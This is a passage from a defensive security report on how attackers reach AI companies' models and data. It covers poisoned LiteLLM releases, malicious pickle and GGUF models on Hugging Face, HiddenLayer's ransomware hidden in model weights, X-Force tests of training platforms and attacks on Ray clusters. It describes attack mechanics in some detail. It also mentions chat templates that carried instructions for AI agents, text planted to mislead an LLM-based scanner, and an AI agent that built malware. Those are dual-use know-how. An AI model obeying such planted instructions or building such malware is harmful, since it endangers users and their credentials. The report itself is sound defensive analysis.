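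Some claim that TeamPCP worked with a ransomware group called Vect, and that a breach at Mercor, an AI data company, began with the LiteLLM packages. Neither LiteLLM's notice nor Martin's report on the arrests mentions Vect or Mercor, so these accounts neither confirm nor rule out the claims. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* repeats a reported tie to LAPSUS$, another extortion group, which is also unconfirmed.

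The theft of credentials in March is well established, as is TeamPCP's wider extortion business, but no ransomware attack has been proven to result from the theft. To prove one, investigators would need to show that the attacker's first credential came from a machine that had run one of the two poisoned versions. A criminal's claim, or the victim's use of LiteLLM, would not be enough.

The theft would still matter to a potential ransomware victim. If the company with the fine-tuned model had installed version 1.82.8 on its training machine, the stealer would have searched that machine's settings for the cloud storage key, which gave access to both the weights and the backups. An attacker who bought the key could have copied the models, then deleted the company's weights and backups without connecting to its network.

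### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October 2026, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. The company's unusually detailed account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), begins on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

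On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system had an unrestricted GitHub token, belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, so that it could propose code changes. GitHub did not require a second factor for the attacker's sensitive actions because it issues this kind of token after the two-factor login. The attacker then ran new jobs in LiteLLM's pipelines to collect whatever secrets the pipelines could read, including two engineers' tokens.

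Next, the attacker tried to make the release system take its code from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's rights to switch off the restriction. LiteLLM normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

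LiteLLM's real pipeline then built and signed the malicious version and published it, this time to the container registries as well as PyPI. LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about an hour and three-quarters and removed the container images about an hour later. According to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), both the stealer and a backdoor ran every time Python started.

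The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. This suggests the attacker wanted to use the models or resell access to them, though other plans are possible. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, so there is no basis for calling this another TeamPCP operation.

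### What each defence would have stopped

Both attacks ended with a stealer on users' machines, but they exploited different weaknesses, so a defence that would have stopped one might have done nothing against the other.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users pin LiteLLM to a known version and hash | Keeps both bad versions out | Keeps the bad version out |
| Users wait a few days before installing a new release | Keeps both bad versions out | Keeps the bad version out |
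| LiteLLM pins Trivy in the same way | Keeps the malicious scanner out of the pipeline | No effect |
| LiteLLM publishes with short-lived credentials | Leaves no lasting PyPI token to steal | No effect, because the attacker used the real pipeline |
| LiteLLM isolates its build machines | Keeps the publishing token away from the scanner | Leaves fewer secrets to collect, but the owner's token was enough |
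| LiteLLM replaces every exposed credential | Cancels the stolen token, if done before 24 March | Stops the attack at its first step |

Pinning means telling the installer exactly which version of each library to use, so that a new release isn't installed unnoticed. The March compromise is good evidence that it works. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which used pinned dependencies, were unaffected, while anyone who installed LiteLLM without a version number during those 40 minutes could have received the stealer.

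Adding a hash makes the pin stricter. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose hash differs from the recorded one. This can matter because a version label may come to point at different code, as the tampered Trivy labels did. The pins also have to cover indirect dependencies, or an agent framework could still install the newest LiteLLM. A hash doesn't help if the file was already malicious when the hash was recorded. A developer who updated the pins on the morning of 24 March would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and the installer would have kept accepting that package.

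For this reason, pinning works best with a waiting period. Some installers can ignore releases newer than a chosen age, and a wait of even one day would have been enough in both attacks. But waiting only helps if somebody discovers the malware before the wait ends. According to Snyk, the March attack was discovered because a bug crashed a machine. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for longer than a typical wait. Security companies reduce this risk by automatically examining new packages, without needing customers to install them first.

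Checking signatures would not have helped in October. LiteLLM had begun signing its container images after March, but a signature only proves which key or pipeline signed a file, and the attacker controlled the pipeline. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, which removes one secret that an attacker could steal. It would not stop an attacker who regained control of the pipeline.

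Comparing the published package with the official source code might have caught both attacks. In March the attackers bypassed the source code, and in October they made the pipeline take code from somewhere else. After the March attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for its earlier releases. An outside company could do the same for a few critical libraries, though the work is laborious when a package includes compiled code.

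A publisher's first defence is to replace long-lived publishing tokens. The token TeamPCP stole was useful because it still worked when the group was ready to publish. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishing, in which a project names the pipeline that may publish its packages and that pipeline receives a credential that expires within minutes. Akamai reports that Telnyx adopted Trusted Publishing after its own compromise.

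Short-lived credentials are fully effective only when the publishing job is isolated from other tools. If the scanner runs in the same job that publishes the package, malicious code in the scanner may be able to request a fresh credential and use it immediately. A safer pipeline runs the scanner on a separate machine without permission to publish, and passes only the scan results to the next step. LiteLLM's new pipeline, which produced its first release on 30 March, added isolated environments and separated the release step more clearly.

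Isolation can limit the damage on the user's side too. Restricting build machines to approved addresses would have stopped the stealer from sending the data it collected to the imitation domain. A machine that tests code also doesn't need the key to the model backups, so the key can be kept off it.

Once the stealer has run, the company has to replace every credential the machine could read, because uninstalling LiteLLM does not protect keys that were already stolen. Datadog advises treating any installation of a poisoned version as "full-credential exposure" and checking the machine for lasting changes as well as for the package itself. Staff should replace the credentials from a clean machine, since a stealer that is still running would collect the new ones too.

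Replacing only some credentials can fail badly, as it did at LiteLLM. Its staff identified the right keys in May but missed one, and the attacker used it to get everything else five months later. LiteLLM might also have prevented the March attack by replacing its pipeline's credentials as soon as the Trivy compromise became known, but only if it had removed the malicious scanner first. TeamPCP was posting taunts about Trivy just after midnight on 20 March, more than four days before the first malicious LiteLLM release.

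### When a security fix cannot wait

Pinning and waiting also delay security fixes. For example, a company with an exposed Langflow server and a strict seven-day wait would have been an easy target for most of a week after the newer Langflow flaw became public.

This delay comes mainly from the waiting period. Pinning prevents automatic updates, but a developer can still change the pin within minutes of a fix coming out. It makes sense for a company to skip the wait when the new version repairs a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or soon will, and the company's own system exposes that flaw. Most releases add features or fix minor bugs, and those can wait.

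The exception needs its own safeguards, because an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix. Before making an exception, staff can check that an independent security advisory names the flaw and the repaired version. They can also install the release first on a machine without valuable credentials and watch where it tries to connect. If the project offers the repair as a small change to the version already in use, staff have much less new code to examine. Taking the vulnerable service off the internet can give them time for these checks.

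LiteLLM's experience in October shows how urgency can lead a publisher to weaken its own safeguards. It had loosened its approval rule that same week to release bug fixes faster, and the attacker took advantage of the change. The owner's token would probably have been enough even under the stricter rule, but the attacker would have had to remove that rule first, which would have left another log entry for someone to notice.

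## A model file that runs code: from the 2022 ransomware demonstration to today's model hubs

Model files in some common formats contain instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions run when someone opens the file. Many developers don't expect this, though they do expect a library such as LiteLLM to contain code. A company that loads one of these model files trusts its author as much as it trusts the author of any program it installs.

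### How loading a file can run code

Serialization turns a program's objects, such as a model, into a file that the program can load later. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and PyTorch, the main library for developing models, uses it in its traditional file format.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when loading the file. There are about 70 kinds of instruction, according to *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022). Most only arrange values in memory, but a few import a Python function and call it with inputs specified in the file. Pickle needs these because values alone are not enough to restore some objects. To restore a date, for example, Python may import its date class and call it with 2026, 12 and 5.

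Pickle does not check whether the function is related to the object. Someone writing a pickle file could replace the date class with Python's print function, and the three numbers with the word "hello". Wickens and colleagues, who worked at the AI security company HiddenLayer, did this to an image-recognition model. When they loaded it, Python displayed "hello" and then returned the weights as usual. An attacker would choose a function that passes commands to the operating system.

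Pickle is designed to let a file run code when it is loaded, and the Python documentation warns users about this. The code runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file. On the example company's training machine, it could read the configuration file that holds the cloud storage key. It also runs before anyone asks the model a question, so testing the model's answers comes too late to prevent harm.

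### HiddenLayer's 2022 demonstration

In December 2022, Wickens and his colleagues showed that a model could launch ransomware this way. They used ResNet18, a small public model that recognises objects in photographs, and a sample of Quantum, ransomware that criminals were using at the time.

HiddenLayer's team hid the ransomware in the weights of a ResNet18 model. ResNet18 stores each weight as a 32-bit number, and the last few bits hardly affect its value. In one of the team's examples, changing the last eight bits of a weight of about −0.0078 moved it by 0.00000024. The team used only the last three bits of each weight, which gives the model's largest layer, with almost 2.4 million weights, room for about 885 kilobytes of hidden data. HiddenLayer says the model lost very little accuracy but gives no figure.

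Loading the weights would not run the code hidden in them, so the team also added instructions to the model's pickle file. These started a small program that examined each block of weights as PyTorch rebuilt it. When the program found the hidden data, it confirmed with a checksum that the data was complete, then ran it. The ransomware started in the Python process's memory and never appeared on the disk as a separate file for antivirus software to inspect.

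HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning is the New Launchpad for Ransomware* describes an attack on a Windows 10 test machine in which the victim only had to load the model. The team also got past Fickling, a free scanner for pickle files, by calling a lesser-known Python function that the scanner did not recognise. They reported the gap to Fickling's developers before publishing.

The demonstration proved that the mechanism works, but not that criminals were using it. The team did not test whether anyone would download the model or whether the ransomware could spread from the first machine. This sample would not have run on a Linux server, where many companies train their models, although the team notes that an attacker could include a version for each operating system. HiddenLayer says that antivirus products missed the model, but it does not name the products, and it sells its own scanner.

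Although hiding the ransomware in the weights was the most striking part of the demonstration, an attacker can skip that step and have the pickle instructions download a program from the internet.

### How common pickle still is

Safer formats have existed for several years. Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, released safetensors in September 2022, and GGUF followed in August 2023. Neither format stores instructions for Python to follow.

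Even so, pickle has remained common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which publishers share models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model. Those with pickle models were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of these downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and the count does not show which version people loaded. The remaining downloads, more than 400 million a month, were from repositories with no safetensors version.

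Pickle is much less common in newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure of 44.9% covers repositories of every age, so the two figures do not show a one-year drop. They suggest that most publishers now choose other formats while many older pickle models stay in use. Some new models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM still use pickle, so a well-known publisher does not guarantee a safe format.

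### What attackers have put on model hubs

Researchers have found many malicious pickle models on Hugging Face. According to Kellas and colleagues, some collected information about the machine, some stole credentials, and others opened a connection that let the attacker type commands. In 2025 they wrote that almost all malicious models on the hub used pickle, but several campaigns in 2026 did not need it.

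HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a real OpenAI release. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository. On Windows machines, the final program stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files with server credentials.

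In under 18 hours, the repository became the top trending item on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

In November, the security company JFrog found a credential stealer in the Python files of a fake Llama model that an attacker had published. Some models need their own Python code, so Hugging Face's software has a setting that lets a repository's code run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that anyone who loaded the fake model with this setting on would have run the stealer before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and its first test sent the agent's API key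 and database password to Hugging Face. The attacker's account later published a version with no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Two days later, a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and some people may have downloaded a model without running anything harmful. The scan counted only malicious GGUF files, so five is not a count of all malicious models on the hub.

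Two of the five models had a Windows remote-access program attached after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything there, so the program could not start by itself. The attacker later changed the chat template, a small program in the file that turns a conversation into the model's input text. The new template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it. The templates in the other three models contained instructions for AI agents.

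Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but people who had downloaded them still had the files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of them still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, with 173 downloads.

Other attackers wanted computing power. In the Russian-language *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, Antipov (2026) reported in October that fake copies of the Qwen2 model mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

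No ransomware attack has been publicly confirmed to have started with a model file. That is only moderately reassuring, since victims rarely publish how the attackers got in. The malware in these cases also steals credentials and gives attackers remote access, which is much of what they need for ransomware and what brokers sell to ransomware groups.

### PyTorch's safer default

PyTorch's developers have made pickle files less dangerous to load. In "weights-only" mode, PyTorch allows a file to call only a short list of functions for rebuilding weights, and stops loading if the file calls anything else. The mode appeared in version 1.13 and became the default in version 2.6.

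The list is too short for some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models and found that this mode would reject at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some developers therefore turn the mode off. The text-analysis library flair turns it off to load its own models, so a company that uses flair can lose the protection without choosing to.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which creates a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That is better than PyTorch's single list, but PickleBall still rejected about one harmless model in five, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

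The safe mode has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with weights-only mode on. The mode was optional in those versions, so this flaw mattered most to users who had turned it on.

In January 2026, GCVE (2026) listed another flaw in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0. A specially made file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 30 January. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that a flaw in Hugging Face software also let malicious models run code.

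Weights-only mode is still well worth using because an attacker then needs an unpatched flaw to run code, whereas ordinary pickle loading runs any code the file contains. But it doesn't offer enough protection to justify opening a stranger's file on a machine that holds the keys to the company's backups.

### What each defence guarantees

Companies can choose a safer format, scan files, check signatures or load models in isolation. Only the safer format and isolation limit what a malicious file can do once someone has opened it.

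| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Loading the weights does not run code from the file, unless the loader itself has a flaw | Altered weights, and unsafe code or templates shipped beside them |
| Scanning | Nothing for certain, though it finds many known kinds of attack | New tricks, files the scanner cannot read, and false alarms |
| Signing | The file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it | Whether the file was harmless when the holder signed it |
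| Isolated loading | Code in the file can reach only what the isolated environment can reach, as long as it cannot escape | Anything inside that environment, and altered weights that staff later copy out |

#### Formats that store only numbers

A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how they are arranged. It has no instructions for calling functions, so HiddenLayer's attack would have failed when the model was loaded. An attacker could still hide ransomware in the least significant bits of the weights, but nothing in the file could extract and run it. The loader also rejects a file if the weights do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end as in the GGUF case.

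The safetensors format does not verify a model's weights, so a model with a backdoor will load normally. Converting a suspicious pickle model to safetensors does not solve this problem. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes pickle code that changes the model to harm its users. Conversion would remove that code, but if the code had already run, the new file could contain the altered weights. Using safetensors also does not protect a company's own models from encryption, since ENCFORGE searches for safetensors files too.

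The rest of the repository also needs checking, because it may contain Python files, a chat template, or an old pickle version that the publisher kept after converting the model. A company can avoid most of this risk by downloading only the files it needs and leaving off the setting that allows code from the repository to run. If a model needs its own code, someone has to review that code as they would any other program. Chat models usually need a chat template, so staff should read the one supplied or replace it with one they trust.

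#### Scanning

A scanner looks for suspicious instructions in a file without loading it. Qin and colleagues compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless pickle models and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Models it could scan | Harmless models it flagged | Malicious models it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
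| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the models that each scanner could read, which makes the existing scanners look better than they are. Seven of the malicious files were packaged in ways that PyTorch and similar software could open but none of the three scanners could. PickleScan's 0% miss rate excludes these files. A company that uses a scanner should therefore treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

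False alarms are the bigger everyday problem. Fickling flagged almost every harmless model because it allows only a few basic Python functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, would flag about 287 of every 1,000 harmless models if they resembled those in the test. Qin and colleagues also inspected 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any. Most were image-detection models that used a general Python function to fetch their own parts by name. An attacker can use the same function, so its presence alone is of little help in telling whether a file is malicious.

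DITTO examines how a file uses each function. It traces the steps that software would take to load the model and records the risky ones without running them. A language model is then used to assess whether those steps look like ordinary loading. The scan takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners.

DITTO's results are promising, but its developers also assembled the test, and two of the malicious files used a trick they had discovered themselves. The results also depend on which language model acts as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mainly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the judge. DITTO caught the one such attack its developers tried, which is weak evidence that it would catch others.

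These rates apply only to pickle files, so they do not show how well a scanner would find a malicious script beside the model or a program attached to a GGUF file. In one of the November models, the attacker put about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would have missed it. Wickens and colleagues had limited success detecting data hidden in weights, because encrypted data looks much like the random variation in a weight's last bits. They recommend looking for the code that would extract it.

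#### Signing

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since. This protects against someone altering the model on a hub or a company's internal server, unless the attacker has the private key.

A signature proves where a file came from, but not that it is harmless. The attacker behind the GGUF models could have signed them with valid signatures. An honest publisher can also sign a harmful file unknowingly, as LiteLLM's pipeline did in October. Signing has no detection rate because a signature check does not look for malware.

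Checking signatures can expose an imitation, since the people behind the fake OpenAI repository could not have signed it with OpenAI's key. This check works only if the user already knows which key to expect and refuses unsigned files. The signature must also cover the whole repository. If it covers only the weights, an attacker can replace a script or template and the check will still pass.

Even without signatures, a company can pin models by hash, as it does libraries. It would then reject a GGUF file whose template had changed since the review. Hashes can also identify known malicious files. KIberblick used one to check the copy on Ollama without downloading it, and confirmed that it was identical to a known malicious file.

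#### Loading in isolation

Wickens and colleagues advise loading downloaded models in a secure sandbox. This could be a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, with no stored credentials and no connection to the internet or the company's network. If the file contains ransomware, it can encrypt only what is on that machine, and staff can delete the machine and start again. Isolation works even when no scanner recognises the attack, but its strength depends on the setup. For example, a container with access to the Docker socket would provide very little isolation.

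A model can appear harmless in a trial run and still be malicious. The credential stealer in the fake OpenAI repository checked for debugging tools, unusually small disks and signs of several common kinds of virtual machine. Malware that recognises a test machine can stay inactive there and run when someone loads the file on a real one. A company that tests a pickle model in isolation and then loads the same file on its training machine therefore loses most of the benefit of the test.

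A better arrangement is to convert the model on the isolated machine. If the example company needed a model that existed only as a pickle file, its staff could load it there, save the weights as safetensors, and copy only the new file to the training machine. Any code in the original file would stay on the isolated machine, even if it had run during the conversion. Staff would then delete that machine. They would also test how the converted model behaves, because the weights could still have been altered.

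## Training platforms as a route to data and models: the IBM X-Force tests

After staff convert and test a downloaded model, they usually move it to wherever the company trains and stores its own models. In many companies this is a training platform, a set of services for preparing data, training models and releasing them. Commercial examples include Azure Machine Learning, Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. Data scientists can download the data and models on these platforms, so an attacker who logs in as one can do the same without a poisoned library or a malicious model file.

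### What a training platform connects

Researchers usually begin in a notebook, a document where they write code, run it piece by piece and see the results. Once the code works, they submit it as a job, which runs on rented machines, often on a schedule. The platform keeps an experiment record of each run, with its settings and test scores. It saves the resulting files in cloud storage and lists the best models in a model registry, where staff choose the version to put into use.

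Every job runs under a cloud identity, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person and has its own permissions. The identity for the example company's weekly retraining job uses the cloud storage key that also gives access to the weights and the backups.

These connections save researchers time but create attack paths. A notebook may contain the password for the registry, where an intruder can see which models performed best. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), which covers the most popular notebook software, already listed ransomware and data theft among the threats. It also noted that researchers use these notebooks to run work on supercomputers, so an intruder may reach much more than one person's files.

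### What the X-Force testers reached

Companies hire X-Force Red, a team at IBM, to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. In January 2025, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, described attacks on Azure Machine Learning, Vertex AI and a smaller platform called BigML. Later that year, *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, added SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source program for experiment records and model registries. All the attacks used valid credentials, which the testers obtained in ways that criminals also use, and none relied on a flaw in the platforms' software.

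| Platform | How the testers got in | What they reached | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Phishing a data scientist | Models to copy and, in the second study, to replace | The data scientist's account could change stored models as well as read them |
| BigML | An API key in a public code repository | Private datasets | The key was public, and BigML's keys never expire |
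| Vertex AI | Phishing an employee, then moving to an ML engineer's computer | Every model the engineer could open | The computer stored the engineer's login tokens |
| SageMaker | Cloud keys in public repositories, or a code-repository token on a shared drive | Models, and control of the machines that run notebooks and jobs | Broad permissions, and automation that ran new code without review |
| MLflow | A password in an Azure notebook | Models in the registry | The password was in plain text |

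Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues have carried out the second study's attacks during authorised tests for clients, so the attacks work in real companies. He does not say how many clients they tested or how often an attempt failed.

In the SageMaker tests, permission to read the model registry and the storage behind it was enough to copy a model. To replace one, the testers needed permission to write to the storage, but only to read SageMaker. The replacement was a pickle file that ran the testers' code when the platform loaded it. Because the registry only points to the model files, restricting access to the registry doesn't protect the files from someone who can write to the storage.

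In the Azure attack, the testers used device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on the real login page and so approves a login on the attacker's device. The victim also completes any second-factor check, so requiring one would not necessarily have stopped the attack. Companies can block this type of login for staff who don't need it.

CloudSEK's *AI Infrastructure as a Strategic Target in Modern Cyber Conflict* (2026) describes a three-day search that found more than 100 exposed credentials for training platforms in public GitHub repositories. The researchers also found more than 80 platforms that anyone could reach from the internet. Some showed their dashboards without a login, and others let any visitor create an account. Some of these may have belonged to students or abandoned trials, so the figures show that such exposure is common but not how many companies are at risk.

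Some weaknesses come from the platform provider. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's code for Vertex AI built the name of a storage area from the customer's project ID and region. Because the name was predictable, an outsider could in some cases replace a model after the customer had uploaded it.

### Why a training job has so much access

The server that answers staff questions at the example company needs the finished weights and the search index, while the training job needs every customer enquiry in the dataset and permission to save new weights. Backup software and cloud administrators may have even more access, but unlike training jobs, they don't normally run code that a researcher has just changed.

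Anyone who can change a training job's code can use the job's permissions. In one of the SageMaker tests, the testers started with only a token for the company's code repository. They altered a project file, the platform's automation fetched and ran the new version, and they gained control of the training machine. Their code was already running under the job's identity, so they did not have to steal its key. A poisoned library or pickle file would have the same access if the job loaded it. According to Hawkins, training machines also often hold credentials for other systems, such as the registry and the company's main data stores.

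Permissions also tend to accumulate. When a job fails because it can't open a folder, the quickest fix is to give it more access. Nothing fails when a job has too much access, so nobody has a pressing reason to reduce it.

An attacker needs only the job's read permission to steal files for extortion, but encrypting them also requires permission to overwrite or delete them. The retraining job's key grants both permissions. The training machine is a convenient place to use the key because it has a fast connection to the storage. It also reads and writes large files every week, so heavy traffic between the two would not look unusual. Sending the files out of the company would be more noticeable.

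Hawkins and Thompson list data extortion among the likely motives for attacking training platforms, but they don't cite a case, and the X-Force testers did not encrypt anything. However, the ready-made Amazon policy that Hawkins used to replace a model gives full access to storage, including permission to delete files. An attacker with the same credential could have deleted the models just as easily.

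### Attacks on Ray clusters

The best-documented attacks on training systems targeted Ray, an open-source program that divides AI work among a group of machines, called a cluster. Ray accepts jobs over the network, and in its usual setup it did not require a login. Its developers meant it for closed networks and told users to provide the security themselves, but many users connected it to the internet anyway.

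Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a campaign that their company, Oligo Security, discovered in early November 2025. The attackers submitted their own jobs to open Ray clusters, then used Ray's scheduler to run malware on every machine. When a job failed for lack of permission, they could read the error in Ray's logs and correct the next attempt.

Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand when it first reported such attacks in March 2024. The count includes servers whether or not they were compromised, as well as some honeypots. One cluster the attackers took over had more than 1,000 machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

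The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and they tried to limit their use of each cluster to about 60% so the owners would not notice. They also stole credentials that gave full control of a company's production database. On another server, they had access to a network drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive would unpack to petabytes, which is hard to believe because model weights barely compress. They do not report that the attackers copied it, encrypted it or demanded a ransom.

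Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. On 5 November, GitLab deleted the repository they used to distribute the malware, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub removed that repository on 17 November, and the attackers opened another account within two hours. Cluster owners had to close the opening themselves. They had no update to install because Ray's developers regarded the missing login as a design choice.

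Attackers have continued to target Ray. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a 2026 worm that spreads through exposed Ray clusters and other cloud services, steals credentials, and deletes traces of TeamPCP, the group behind the March LiteLLM packages. In August 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a different Ray flaw, which did have an update. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the update or stop using Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

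### The claim that hackers stole Novo Nordisk's models

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk (2026) announced on 11 June 2026 that intruders had entered a limited number of its internal IT systems and copied non-public data, including personal data. It took some systems offline but said its core operations were unaffected. The affected data listed in its *Incident update* include information about clinical trial patients, such as year of birth, sex and health data, which the company stores without names. Neither notice mentions AI models.

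An extortion group called FulcrumSec claims to have taken much more. It says it spent over two months in Novo Nordisk's networks and demanded $25 million, which the company refused to pay. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that the group claims to have copied 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's Hugging Face accounts, supposedly making up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes it says it took.

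The group describes a route similar to the one in the X-Force tests. It says it found credentials in code that the company's web pages send to every visitor's browser, and that it also used a GitHub token with access to hundreds of repositories. According to HIPAA Journal, the group says those repositories contained passwords for databases and service accounts, which gave it access to hundreds of other systems. If this is true, the attackers reached the models without exploiting a flaw in any AI software.

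The claim deserves some credence. A researcher who follows FulcrumSec told Reuters that the group's claims are usually "quite legit". FulcrumSec published three models as samples and later released what it said were another 30, along with 70 datasets, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. The two releases add up to the original count of 33 models, but this does not prove that the files are genuine.

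The group's inventories are harder to reconcile. *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) describes one that includes a 16.7-gigabyte model, records of 113 training runs and only about 407 megabytes of training data. The later release supposedly included around half a terabyte of microscope images alone, so the shorter inventory may cover only part of the material.

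Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the data. A Novo Nordisk spokesperson told Information Age that the company was aware of claims that someone had published its data, but did not confirm them. It is certain that some data was stolen, and plausible but unconfirmed that the models were too.

FulcrumSec does not encrypt files, so Novo Nordisk would still have its models even if the whole claim were true. The threat would be that a competitor could use them, and the group seems to have had trouble judging how serious that threat was. It wrote that 99% of what the models can do "is over our heads". It later claimed that Chinese buyers were interested, but said it had decided to publish the files instead. Customer records are easier for a criminal to price than a specialised research model, which may be worth a great deal to a few companies, but they would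 have to be willing to buy it from an extortion group.

### Limiting what a job can do

A training job has to both read and write, but a company can limit it to reading from one place and writing to another. The example company could let its retraining job read the customer enquiries without changing them, and save new weights only in a results folder. A small release program, which researchers can't edit, would use a second identity to copy tested models from that folder to the registry. The backup system would fetch its own copies using a third identity in a separate cloud account, so no key on the training machine would give access to the backups.

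An attacker who took over the retraining job could still ruin that week's model, but could not encrypt the enquiries, the released weights or the backups. How permissions work depends on the cloud provider. On Amazon's storage, permission to create a file normally includes permission to overwrite one with the same name, so a company that uses it should keep old versions of the results and prevent the job from deleting them.

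This separation protects less against theft, since the attacker could still copy the enquiries. Hawkins and Thompson pass on advice to limit each service account on Vertex AI to a single pipeline, which reduces how much an attacker can read with one stolen account. Hawkins also recommends that storage accept connections only from approved addresses. A key found in a public repository would then be useless to someone outside the company's network. An attacker already on the training machine would have an approved address, so the company would also need to restrict where that machine can send data.

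Short-lived credentials limit the damage from leaked keys like those the testers found in notebooks and repositories. The platform gives each job a credential when it starts, perhaps for an hour, and renews it while the job runs. A copy left in a public repository soon stops working. As in a build pipeline, though, an attacker who controls the running job can use each new credential. In the Ray campaign, one of the attackers' remote connections stayed open for 22 hours.

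A company can require approved job definitions to stop attackers from changing a job's code, as in the SageMaker test. A job definition specifies which version of the code runs, with which libraries, on which data and under which identity. If a second person has to approve changes to any job with access to the full dataset, a stolen repository token alone won't let an attacker run new code in that job. The reviewer might still miss malicious code, particularly inside a library.

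Logs from the registry and storage can reveal an attack, but companies often have to turn them on. MLflow needs extra settings to record requests in enough detail, and Vertex AI customers have to enable logs of who read which data. For SageMaker, Hawkins wrote a search that flags an account if it lists the models, looks up their details and downloads files within 24 hours. The search might also flag a researcher who is comparing models, and Hawkins does not report how many false alarms it produces.

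Logs help a company judge an extortion demand even when they don't stop the theft. FulcrumSec says nobody noticed it in Novo Nordisk's Hugging Face accounts until it contacted the company. A victim with complete download records could check within hours whether attackers had taken what they claimed, before deciding how to respond.

### Whether the controls slow research

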